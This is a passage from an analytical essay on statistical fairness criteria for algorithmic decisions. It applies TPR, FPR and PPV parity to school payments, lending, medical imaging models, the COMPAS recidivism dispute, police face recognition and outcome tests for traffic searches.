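Loi and colleagues point out that separation has an awkward consequence when more Black than white children would leave early. Among the children who get nothing, 17% of the Black children (100 of 580) would leave, compared with 7% of the white children (50 of 690). Among those who get the money, 71% of the Black children needed it, compared with 48% of the white children. The city therefore appears to favour white children. Loi and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but they think that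 any violation of separation or sufficiency is counterintuitive to some extent. They also think that their principle gives the best available argument for which result to accept.

Switching to TPR parity barely helps. It would let the city change its mistaken payments freely, but to raise the white figure from 7% to 17% without changing anything else, the city would have to pay 560 of the 800 white children who would stay anyway.

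The freedom that TPR parity does give the city is harder to defend. The city could mistakenly pay 5% of the Black children who would stay in school anyway and 40% of the white ones (30 and 320 children) and still meet TPR parity. None of these children needed the money to stay. But families want cash whether or not their child would leave school, and most of these windfalls go to white families. The city could have spent the same money on the 150 children it missed.

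### Borrowers who default

A loan made by mistake may hurt the person who receives it, an objection that Baumann and Heitz raise to their own argument for TPR parity. The invented bank described at the start meets TPR parity but lends to 160 applicants in Group 1 who would default. If it lent to Group 1's would-be defaulters at Group 2's rate, only about 46 of them would take on a debt they couldn't repay, but TPR parity doesn't take the other 114 into account.

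This also weakens the credit-score study's point about incentives. The profit figures include the lender's losses from bad loans but not any harm to borrowers. If defaulting also hurts borrowers, minority defaulters bear part of the harm from the lender's poor predictions, which they can't improve.

One reply is that borrowers choose to apply and so share responsibility for the result. That has some force, though a bank with records of thousands of similar borrowers may be able to judge the risk better than the applicant can. A second reply is that we should want to reduce this harm and needn't care about equalising it. The bank could equalise its false positive rates by making 200 more bad loans in Group 2, which would help nobody. This is a good reason not to enforce equality in that way, but it doesn't make the existing distribution fair.

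### Missed diagnoses

In medical screening, D=1 can mean that a model flags an image and Y=1 that the patient has the disease. Sick patients have a claim to be flagged, and the true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of them who are. A false negative is a missed diagnosis, which can delay treatment.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, looked for unequal rates of missed diagnoses in CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. They tested it on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and compared it with three board-certified radiologists on 666 images from one of the American datasets. CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, but its false negative rates differed more between groups than the radiologists'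 did.

In 39,053 images from the Spanish dataset, the gap in missed diagnoses between women and men exceeded five percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well, and the largest gap was 24.1 points. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, the gap exceeded 20 points for 45 findings. In the largest American dataset, the model was more likely to wrongly classify women, younger patients and Black patients as healthy, and the rate was higher still for Black women.

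Some of the extreme figures should be read with caution. The 24.1-point gap comes from a finding with only 102 cases, and Yang and colleagues give a confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. If about half of those cases were women, the usual formula would give a margin of up to 19 points either way, much wider than the reported interval. For another finding, the gap between the age groups was 100 points, probably because one group had only a handful of cases.

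A newer and larger comparison partly supports this. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with one cut-off for all patients. Within each of the two American hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in sensitivity, but 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other had a significant racial difference in false positive rate. Sensitivity differed more often between the sexes. In tests that averaged over hospitals, and in some cases also over image types and age bands, the sex difference was significant for 28 to 43 models and the racial difference for at most 6.

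This doesn't show that the models meet TPR parity by race. The TPR depends only on patients who have the disease, and there are often few of them in a minority group. One of the two hospitals had just 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients, most of whom would not have any given finding. Among that hospital's patients under 40, the models typically detected 50% of findings for Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% for white patients, which would be a serious difference if it is real.

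How a statistical test handles repeat images matters too, because hospitals often take several X-rays of one patient. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels at random, so that no real difference existed, a test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in sensitivity 21% of the time. A test that kept each patient's images together found one 6.5% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

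In both studies, groups with more missed diagnoses tended to have fewer false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well for each race, so the shared cut-off seems to cause the problem. A hospital could consider separate cut-offs before retraining a model. How well the models ranked patients did often differ between age groups, however.

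*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no notable differences between an AI system and the first human reader across groups defined by age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density, although some groups had few cancers. But the study compares the AI with a human within each group. If both missed a larger share of cancers in the same group, the comparison could still show no notable difference, even though TPR parity would fail.

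### When the recorded outcome is wrong

TPR parity also depends on knowing who has Y=1. Hardt and colleagues warn that measurements of the outcome may be unreliable or biased. In medicine, the recorded Y is often a doctor's judgement, and doctors may overlook a disease more often in some groups than in others.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested what such errors do to a model that learns from them. They took standard datasets and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative in the data used for training and validation. They left the test data unchanged, so that they could measure the effect against the original outcomes. The table gives the gap in true positive rates in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

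| Data and groups | No outcomes changed | 20% changed | All changed | How well other features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), white and Black defendants | 17 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

In the last column, 0.5 means that the other features reveal nothing about the group and 1 means that they identify it perfectly. If they reveal the group, the model can learn to predict negative outcomes for that group in particular. Otherwise, the false outcomes lower its predictions for everyone. In the employment data, the white group's true positive rate also fell, so the gap stayed small even though the disadvantaged group was worse off than before.

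Ceccon and colleagues found that leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data had much less effect, except on the income data for men and women, where the gap rose from 8 to 21 points. They conclude that a group can be better off missing from the data than included with 20% of its positive outcomes changed. The averages mostly support this, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

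These experiments measure gaps against outcomes that the researchers did not alter. A hospital usually has only the biased record, which can hide the gap. For example, a model might find 85 of 100 sick men and 60 of 100 sick women. If the doctors who labelled the images overlooked 30 of the 40 women whom the model also missed, the record contains only 70 sick women. The model found 60 of them, so its measured true positive rate for women is 86%, and an auditor would see almost perfect parity. If the doctors' errors were unrelated to the model's, the measured rate would still be about 60%. Their errors are likely to overlap when the model learned from labels like these.

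Errors in the record can also exaggerate a gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline structures in medical images by measuring how much their outlines overlap with the recorded ones. In one test, the recorded outlines were artificially enlarged, and the measured gap between groups was 8.28 when the true gap was 1.65. Shrinking the recorded outlines instead made the measured gap too small. Trying to close the measured gap could therefore widen the true one.

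*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if recording errors are equally common in every group, a model that meets separation on the faulty record also has equal true positive rates on the real outcomes. If the errors are more common in one group, a model can meet separation on the record without meeting it on the real outcomes.

Often the outcome is simply missing. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate this. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the resulting error for each group a:

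$$\text{measured TPR}_a = \text{TPR}_a \times \frac{\text{real number with } Y=1}{\text{estimated number with } Y=1}$$

In Group 1 of the loan example, 600 applicants would repay, and the bank approves 480 of them, a true positive rate of 80%. If the bank estimates that only 60 of the applicants it refused would have repaid, instead of the actual 120, it will calculate the rate as 480 out of 540, or 89%. If it correctly calculates 80% for Group 2, it will see a nine-point gap that doesn't exist, and might respond by approving fewer of the Group 1 applicants who would repay.

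The school programme has another problem, because the money is meant to change the outcome. A child who would have left but stays because of the payment looks in the records like a child who never needed it. In the example above, the city reaches 75% of the children who would leave in each group. If the payment keeps half of the Black children and two-thirds of the white children in this 75% in school, the records will contain 250 Black children who left, 150 of them with the money, and 100 white children who left, 50 of them with the money. The measured true positive rates are then 60% and 50%, although the real rate is 75% in both groups.

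Researchers can sometimes measure the outcome independently, though schools and banks rarely can. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* describes a study of fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen levels. The researchers compared the devices' readings with arterial blood samples from 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units, so whether a patient counted as having low oxygen didn't depend on the device.

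## When should people who deserve no harm run equal risks of it?

FPR parity requires that people with Y=0 get D=1 equally often in every group. It suits decisions where D=1 is a harm that only Y=1 would justify. Detention before trial is the standard example. Judges can't see the future, so some will always detain defendants who would not have reoffended. FPR parity doesn't limit how often this happens, but it requires these harmless defendants to face the same risk whatever their race. Under the loan coding, the same requirement would be TPR parity.

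### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, kept the pretrial ones, and searched public records for later arrests. Northpointe labels COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", and counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested for a new offence within two years.

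If we treat the higher-risk label as D=1 and a new arrest as Y=1, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
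| FOR | 35% | 29% |

If COMPAS's false positive rate had been the same for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would have given the higher-risk label to about 421 of the Black defendants with no new arrest instead of 805. The disparity is larger if only high scores count as D=1, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a false positive is bad for the offender and a false negative is good. Black defendants fared worse on both kinds of error, with more false positives and fewer false negatives.

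Northpointe called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. If more members of one group are at high risk, more of them will score above any cut-off, including some who turn out to be harmless. The company also said the wrong predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge who sees a high score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, but can use the fact that about six in ten defendants with such scores do, whatever their race. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have equal predictive values and equal error rates of both kinds.

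In its answer to the company, ProPublica asked readers to look at the tool from the defendants' perspective. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that the tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from a defendant's. ProPublica added that COMPAS had rated 59% of Black defendants as higher-risk, while only 51% had a new arrest; for white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. Accurate estimates can produce the same pattern, so these figures alone don't show that the tool exaggerates the danger from Black defendants and plays down the danger from white defendants. If 100 defendants each have a 60% risk and the cut-off is 50%, all 100 are rated higher-risk but only 60 reoffend.

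The same article also mixed up its denominators. It said that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the percentages of defendants with no new arrest who had been labelled higher-risk. Among the defendants labelled higher-risk, 37% of the Black and 41% of the white ones had no new arrest, so white defendants did slightly worse by the measure the article describes.

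Northpointe's defence has gaps too. The four-point difference in PPV is about as large as its margin of error, so PPV parity may well hold. The six-point difference in FOR is too large to explain that way, so these data don't show full sufficiency. The tool also fails Northpointe's own fairness test when the groups are women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate risk assessment for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

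ProPublica's two-year dataset also mistakenly included too many people who reoffended, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This inflates the PPVs in the table, because they depend on the mix of people who do and don't reoffend. It hardly affects the false positive rates, which cover only people who don't reoffend, so the finding that made the story famous still holds.

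### What FPR parity would require of a judge

Baumann and Heitz used ProPublica's data for their jail-or-release case. They trained a simple statistical model on two-thirds of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Their imagined judge detains everyone whose predicted risk reaches a cut-off and tries to get as many decisions right as possible, so jailing a harmless defendant counts as much as releasing a dangerous one.

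| | Same cut-off for everyone | FPR parity |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for African American defendants | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Cut-off for Caucasian defendants | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| FPR, African American defendants | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| FPR, Caucasian defendants | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Share of correct decisions | 0.668 | 0.662 |

Parity costs the judge about six correct decisions in every thousand, which is cheap.

The burden on harmless white defendants is much larger. If we apply these rates to the 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants in ProPublica's table who had no new arrest, parity would keep about 90 of the Black defendants out of jail and put about 134 more of the white defendants in, so the court would detain about 44 more harmless people overall.

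Moving both groups to 30% is only partly levelling down, because Black defendants gain. Pure levelling down would leave their rate at 35% and raise the white rate to match. But of the 14 points between the groups, nine disappear because white defendants become worse off and only five because Black defendants become better off. Herlitz (2022), in *Predictive fairness*, proposes giving priority to the worse off, which means preferring a method that is relatively better for members of the worse-off group. That would favour 30% for both groups over 35% and 21%, but it would not support 35% for both, because that helps nobody.

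Most of the levelling down comes from the judge's goal rather than from FPR parity. The judge could instead raise the African American cut-off until that group's FPR also fell to 21%. No harmless defendant would be worse off, but more people who go on to reoffend would be free, and this judge considers that just as bad as jailing harmless people. Someone who thought a wrongful detention ten times as bad as a wrongful release would detain only defendants whose predicted risk was above 91% (10/11), and so would wrongly detain far fewer people.

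Parity also means that a white defendant with a predicted risk of 47% goes to jail while a Black defendant with the same predicted risk goes home. Whether that is unfair to the white defendant depends on whether fairness requires treating people with the same risk the same way, or giving people who are equally harmless the same chance of being jailed. Most of the philosophical argument is about this question.

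Baumann and Heitz treat unequal rates of wrongful release as irrelevant to fairness, because they see the jailing of harmless people as the main problem. This leaves out a large disparity in ProPublica's table, where nearly half of the white defendants who were arrested again had a low-risk label, compared with 28% of the Black ones. If judges followed the labels, white reoffenders would go free much more often than Black reoffenders.

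Wrongful releases also harm people outside the courtroom. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes judging risk-assessment tools by whether they do a minority more good than harm overall, counting crime victims as well as defendants. This matters because victims of violence are often the same race as the offender. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) replies with a hypothetical exam that gives many well-prepared men poor grades. Less-prepared men who never took it benefit because they face weaker competition for jobs, but Hellman doesn't think their gain makes the exam fair to the men who took it. This seems right about fairness between test-takers, but a court choosing a cut-off still has to consider the victims.

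### Does a gap in error rates show unfairness?

Long (2020) argues against FPR parity as a measure of fairness in *Fairness in machine learning*. The exam taken by Buddhist and Muslim students is adapted from Long's grading example, which has 30 students in each section of a course. Grades on the exam were equally reliable for both groups. If a B is the harm, the students who don't deserve it are those who wrote A papers. Of these, 100 of the 102 Buddhist students get a B, compared with 1 of the 201 Muslim students.

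Long argues that students would have no reason to prefer the group with the better rate. If the grader looks only at the paper, a student's paper would get the same grade in either group. The rates differ because the groups contain different papers.

This argument keeps the whole paper fixed. But a student who knows only that they will write an A paper, and not what will be in it, would much rather be in the Muslim group. Fair equality of chances keeps only the justifier fixed, so it supports that preference. I don't think either choice of what to keep fixed is obviously wrong. The drawback of keeping the whole paper fixed is that any procedure that ignores group membership passes automatically, however badly its mistakes are distributed. For the same reason, the argument applies to all four metrics, although Long directs it at FPR parity. Moving a student to the other group changes neither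 the grade nor the quality of the paper, so a gap in PPV or FOR gives no reason to prefer one group either.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, attacks a longer list of criteria. As *People are not coins* (2022) sets out the example, each person has a coin with a label that gives its true probability of landing heads. The coin can be thrown only once, and a person whose coin lands heads is a "heads person". The algorithm simply repeats the label as its prediction. Nothing could be fairer, or more accurate. Now send the people to two rooms, one where most labels are close to 0 or 1 and one where they are closer to 0.5. The following numbers are invented, with 100 people in each room and a prediction of heads for anyone with a label above 0.5:

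| | Room 1: fifty labels of 0.9, fifty of 0.1 | Room 2: fifty labels of 0.6, fifty of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 90% | 60% |
| FOR | 10% | 40% |

In the coin example, parity fails for all four metrics even though the base rates are the same. Of the 11 criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration holds, because 90% of the people with a label of 0.9 are heads people. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

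This supports only half of Northpointe's position, though people sometimes take it as support for the company. A risk score of 7 may indicate the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, and that kind of property holds in the coin example. PPV parity, which groups together everyone above the cut-off, fails in that example, as does FPR parity.

*People are not coins* replies that risk scores for people are morally different from predictions about coins. A coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a tool like COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from the behaviour of other people with similar files. Someone may reasonably object to bearing more of the errors that come from being judged by others' conduct. This reply can be used to defend any of the four metrics, but it gives no reason to choose one over the others.

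Another reply is that one example can't settle every case. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration between groups and having unequal error rates are each unfair in some contexts but not in others. If so, the coin example refutes the claim that FPR parity is necessary everywhere, but not the claim that it is necessary for detention. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also treats unequal false positive rates as undesirable and discusses correcting them after an algorithm has made its predictions.

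Calibration may not deserve its exemption either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes its defenders' frequent claim that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, because people belong to many groups at once. A Black woman with a high COMPAS score can be told that such scores mean roughly the same for Black and white defendants, and also that they overstate the danger from women, so calibration by race doesn't settle what her score means.

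### Hellman's defence of error rates

Hellman, a legal scholar, thinks the two sides of the COMPAS dispute used measures that serve different purposes. Predictive values help a judge decide how confident to be that someone with a high score will reoffend. What to do about that belief depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Jurors who think it somewhat more likely than not that John punched Bill should hold John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, even though their belief is the same in both.

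Equal predictive values are useful when a judge doesn't know which group a defendant belongs to, but Hellman doubts that they have much to do with fair treatment. Suppose an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's. To decide whether it is unfair to men, we would want to know whether it gives them worse or better grades than they deserve.

Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate for each group. For COMPAS, that ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). At first sight, the tool seems to reflect a judgment that missing a reoffender is the worse mistake when the defendant is Black, and that a false alarm is the worse mistake when the defendant is white. Applying a lower standard of proof to Black defendants than to white ones would have a similar effect, and would clearly be discrimination.

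Hellman admits that the appearance is misleading. A single cut-off produces different ratios whenever one group has more high-risk members. A gap is therefore a sign that something may be wrong, and a reason to check two things. One is whether the data are accurate. Researchers can't observe reoffending directly, so they count arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

Biased arrest data could make the real gap larger than the recorded one. If the police catch Black reoffenders more reliably than white reoffenders, the white defendants with no new arrest include more people who did reoffend. COMPAS flags reoffenders more often than people who do not reoffend, so these uncaught reoffenders raise the recorded white false positive rate. The rate among white defendants who really did not reoffend would be lower than the recorded 23%.

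It also matters whether the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice. If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that takes this into account makes no factual mistake, but it keeps these victims in prison longer because someone once wronged them.

Hellman's measure, the ratio of false positive to false negative rates, can be equal across groups even when their FPRs differ. If the two rates are 40% and 20% in one group and 20% and 10% in another, the ratio is the same, but harmless members of the first group run twice the risk of a false positive. The argument gives a reason to look at TPR and FPR together, with PPV and FOR serving mainly as guides to belief. It doesn't show that anyone should equalise one of these rates. Hellman would rather make predictions more accurate for everyone, including by using race to determine how an algorithm weighs other traits. Unstable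 housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people. Another option is to change the consequences of a high score, since unequal false positives would matter much less if they led to help instead of jail.

In practice, belief and action are harder to separate. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats a score as less fair the more outcomes differ between groups among people with the same score. One reason it gives is that if Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at different rates, a judge who can see their race and cares about reoffending has an incentive to treat them differently. This is a good reply to Hellman, because unreliable scores then lead to unequal treatment. But the argument defends calibration, and supports PPV parity only indirectly.

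### People far from the cut-off

Error rates also depend on people whose risk was never in doubt. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) lists this problem, called infra-marginality, among several objections to equal error rates. Suppose the police in Broward County start arresting Black residents for trivial reasons, and COMPAS correctly rates them all as low-risk. About 1,640 such arrests would lower the Black false positive rate to the white rate of 23%. The same 805 harmless defendants would still be labeled higher-risk, and many other people would have been arrested needlessly.

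These extra arrests add only true negatives, so they lower the FPR and the FOR without changing the TPR or the PPV. Adding people who obviously would reoffend, and whom the tool flags, would instead raise the TPR and the PPV. The objection therefore applies to all four metrics. The rates are still useful, but an auditor who sees a gap shrink needs to know whether the decisions changed or only the people being assessed.

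Narayanan (2025) raises a more radical objection in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people, and that one has to study the organisations and politics around them. This applies to all four metrics when D is a prediction. ProPublica's figures, for example, count labels, not detentions. A judge could ignore the labels, follow them only for some defendants, or treat a medium score differently from a high one. One would therefore have to compare the judges' decisions to find out whether harmless Black defendants ran a higher risk of jail. Beigang draws a more moderate conclusion in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, that biased predictions and unjust allocations are separate problems that need separate solutions.

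### False matches in police face recognition

Many of these objections depend on groups differing in how risky or predictable their members are. Face recognition is a harder case for these objections. Police use it to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces. Here D=1 means the system returns a match and Y=1 means the person is in the database, so a false positive is a match for someone who isn't in the database.

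In 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on its test of the algorithm behind face searches in the Police National Database. At one setting, the false positive rates were:

| People searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for Black people is more than a hundred times the rate for white people, and it is an average of very different rates for Black women and Black men.

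Northpointe could say that more Black defendants had the kind of record that predicts arrest. I can't easily think of a similar defence for the face recognition software. The likely explanation is that it is worse at telling Black women apart, unless the database happens to contain more faces that resemble theirs. Long's argument is also less convincing here, because it involves imagining that people move to another group while their files stay the same, and here the file is a picture of the person's face.

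However, the rates don't directly measure an innocent person's risk. The police may visit the person whose picture the search returns, not the person in the search image. An innocent person's risk also depends on how often the police run searches, whose pictures they keep, and how carefully an officer checks the result.

Reducing the gap doesn't require levelling down either. The police can demand a closer resemblance before the system returns a match. This reduces false matches in every group, but the police also miss more of the people they are looking for.

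## When should positive decisions be equally well founded in each group?

PPV parity requires that among people with D=1, the share with Y=1 is the same in every group. For a bank, this means that men and women who get loans repay them equally often. Deriving PPV parity from fair equality of chances looks odd, because the derivation treats the outcome as the benefit and the decision as the justifier. Taken literally, it implies that getting a loan gives people a claim to repay it, and that being detained gives defendants a claim to reoffend.

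Equal PPVs could matter because some decisions, such as advice about safety, may give people a claim to a good outcome. Alternatively, they may matter as evidence that the decision maker required equally good grounds for a positive decision in each group.

### Advice that people rely on

Loi and colleagues illustrate the first idea with a company that lets amateurs drive in a Formula 1 race. It collects data while each client drives alone for ten hours, then estimates the client's risk of a fatal crash and recommends racing or staying away. D=1 is a recommendation to race, and Y=1 means the client avoids a fatal crash.

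Loi and colleagues assume that survival is the only benefit that counts, so U=Y. They also assume that clients who race on the company's recommendation deserve to survive, while clients who ignore a warning have no comparable claim, so J=D. They connect this to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's argument that if city officials take every necessary precaution when moving hazardous material, people who ignore an adequate warning and get hurt can't hold the officials liable.

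On these assumptions, fair equality of chances yields full sufficiency. Survival rates must match across groups among clients who race on a recommendation, and also among those who race despite a warning. If only the clients with a recommendation have a claim that matters for fairness, the second condition drops out and PPV parity remains:

$$P(\text{survives} \mid \text{recommendation to race}, \text{woman}) = P(\text{survives} \mid \text{recommendation to race}, \text{man})$$

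Suppose the company recommends racing to 2,000 men and 500 women, and two of the men and two of the women die. The PPV is 99.9% for men and 99.6% for women. The women ran four times the risk, even though the PPVs differ by only 0.3 percentage points. A woman could complain that she trusted the same recommendation as the men but it was less reliable for her.

Loi and colleagues admit that they chose a somewhat unusual moral theory to make the example work. The theory leaves out injuries short of death and the pleasure of driving, and they think that counting the pleasure might support a different metric. They say that the cases in which fairness requires separation or sufficiency are highly special, and that it could turn out that no valid theory of justice ever supports sufficiency, though they believe otherwise.

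Hertweck and Heitz are more doubtful. They find it unclear why sufficiency would matter morally, since a violation doesn't prove that the decision maker held the groups to different standards. They report only one possible argument, the one about recommendations and warnings, and illustrate it with a rental company that tells a customer that driving a Ferrari would be dangerous for them.

Loi and colleagues also mention film recommendations and insurance. A system that recommends films should be equally good at predicting what men and women will like. People who pay the same insurance premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group. Here the premium is treated as the decision, and a customer who pays more is entitled to get more back.

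Cases like these are uncommon among the decisions that the fairness literature usually discusses. People care about getting a job or spending a night in jail regardless of what the decision implies about their prospects. But people also rely on many smaller recommendations, such as an app's classification of a mushroom as safe to eat, and PPV parity is a natural requirement for these. Loans are a borderline case. Some borrowers may take the bank's approval as a sign that they can afford the loan, and if approved borrowers default more often in one group, borrowers in that group had more reason to regret trusting the bank. However, a bank usually judges whether a loan will be profitable and doesn't promise that it will be good for the borrower.

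### The outcome test

The second rationale is that a positive decision should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Suppose that 90% of the men who pass a professional exam are competent, compared with 70% of the women. Employers who know this may trust a woman's pass less, which hurts the competent women too. Northpointe defended COMPAS with a similar argument about high-risk labels.

Economists use the same comparison, which they call the outcome test, to look for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed it in 1957. He argued that if a bank applies the same standard to everyone, minority borrowers should repay as often as white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on the whole. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably lent only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. Hertweck and Heitz describe a bank that lends to men whose probability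 of repaying is above 30%, but to women only if theirs is above 70%. The women who get loans will then repay them far more often than the men.

For police searches, D=1 means that the driver is searched and Y=1 means that the driver is carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon. The PPV is the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. (In online advertising, Baumann and colleagues note, it is the click-through rate.) Because a search is a burden rather than a benefit, a lower PPV suggests that a group is treated worse. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police have probably searched Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

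The outcome test is appealing partly because it needs only the results of the searches that took place. The older approach, benchmarking, compares how often the police search each group, but a higher rate might reflect a real difference in how often drivers carry contraband. Ruling this out requires comparing drivers who looked equally suspicious, and few records contain enough detail. Lenders also have the data the outcome test needs, since a bank knows which of its borrowers repaid their loans. Courts lack it when D=1 is detention, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended.

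The outcome test and the argument from advice require the same equality, but they differ on who has a complaint when it fails. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the outcome test suggests that the bank was too strict with women. But if approval gives borrowers a claim to a good outcome, the men have the complaint, because more of them end up in default. The same reversal occurs with searches, because drivers found with contraband may face arrest. A low hit rate therefore means that the searched drivers in that group fare better on average, but it would be perverse to conclude that the police had favoured them. The outcome test therefore needs a different justification from the one in the racing case.

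### Police searches in North Carolina

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

| Drivers | Stops | Share searched | Hit rate | Searches that found nothing, per 1,000 stops |
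|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 21 |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 38 |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 33 |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13 |

The outcome test indicates discrimination against Black, Hispanic and Asian drivers, whose hit rates are lower than that of white drivers. Benchmarking gives the same result for Black and Hispanic drivers, but not for Asian drivers, whom the police searched least often.

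PPV parity constrains the share of searches that fail, but not how often the police search each group. Black and white hit rates differ by only three percentage points, but a stopped Black driver was almost twice as likely as a stopped white driver to go through a search that found nothing (last column). Even if the hit rates had been identical, the difference in search rates would have left most of this gap in place.

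The two tests disagreed in 42 of the 100 departments, with one suggesting bias against Black drivers and the other bias against white drivers. Both pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one.

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, found similar differences in search rates on a larger scale. They collected records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Officers searched 2.0% of the white drivers they stopped, 3.5% of the Black drivers and 3.8% of the Hispanic drivers. After they adjusted for age, gender, time and place, the odds of a search were 2.1 times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic drivers.

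### Infra-marginality

The outcome test can go wrong because a hit rate is an average. Write p for the chance that a driver is carrying contraband, as it appears to the officer, and t for the cut-off at which the officer decides to search. If the officer's estimates are right, the hit rate in group a is

$$\text{PPV}_a = E(p \mid p \ge t_a, A=a)$$

The drivers at the margin, whom the officer only just decides to search, would reveal the cut-off. But the average also includes everyone further above the cut-off, and one group may have more such people than another. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects error rates.

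Simoiu and colleagues give an example with two easily distinguished types of white driver, who have a 1% and a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and two types of Black driver, who have a 1% and a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers, although the officers used the same cut-off for everyone.

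Different cut-offs can also produce equal hit rates. Here is an invented example with 1,000 drivers in each group:

| Chance of carrying contraband | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 100 |
| 30% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 800 | 800 |

Suppose the police search Group 1 drivers who have at least a 25% chance of carrying contraband, but search Group 2 drivers only if the chance is at least 35%. They find contraband on about 80 of the 200 drivers they search in Group 1 and about 40 of the 100 they search in Group 2. The hit rate is 40% in both groups, so PPV parity holds, even though the police search drivers with a 30% chance in Group 1 but not in Group 2.

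If the police ended this double standard and used a 25% threshold for everyone, the hit rate in Group 2 would fall to 35%. If they used a 35% threshold for everyone, the hit rate in Group 1 would rise to 50%. PPV parity would fail either way. An order to equalise hit rates could therefore lead the police to return to the double standard. In some situations, a decision maker under such an order does best by picking the least promising candidates from one group.

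In 2001, the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd tried to defend the outcome test with a model, which Simoiu and colleagues describe. The model assumes that drivers weigh the gain from carrying contraband against the risk of a search, while officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of searching. In equilibrium, the hit rate equals the cut-off, so the problem disappears. But the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is, an assumption critics found hard to believe.

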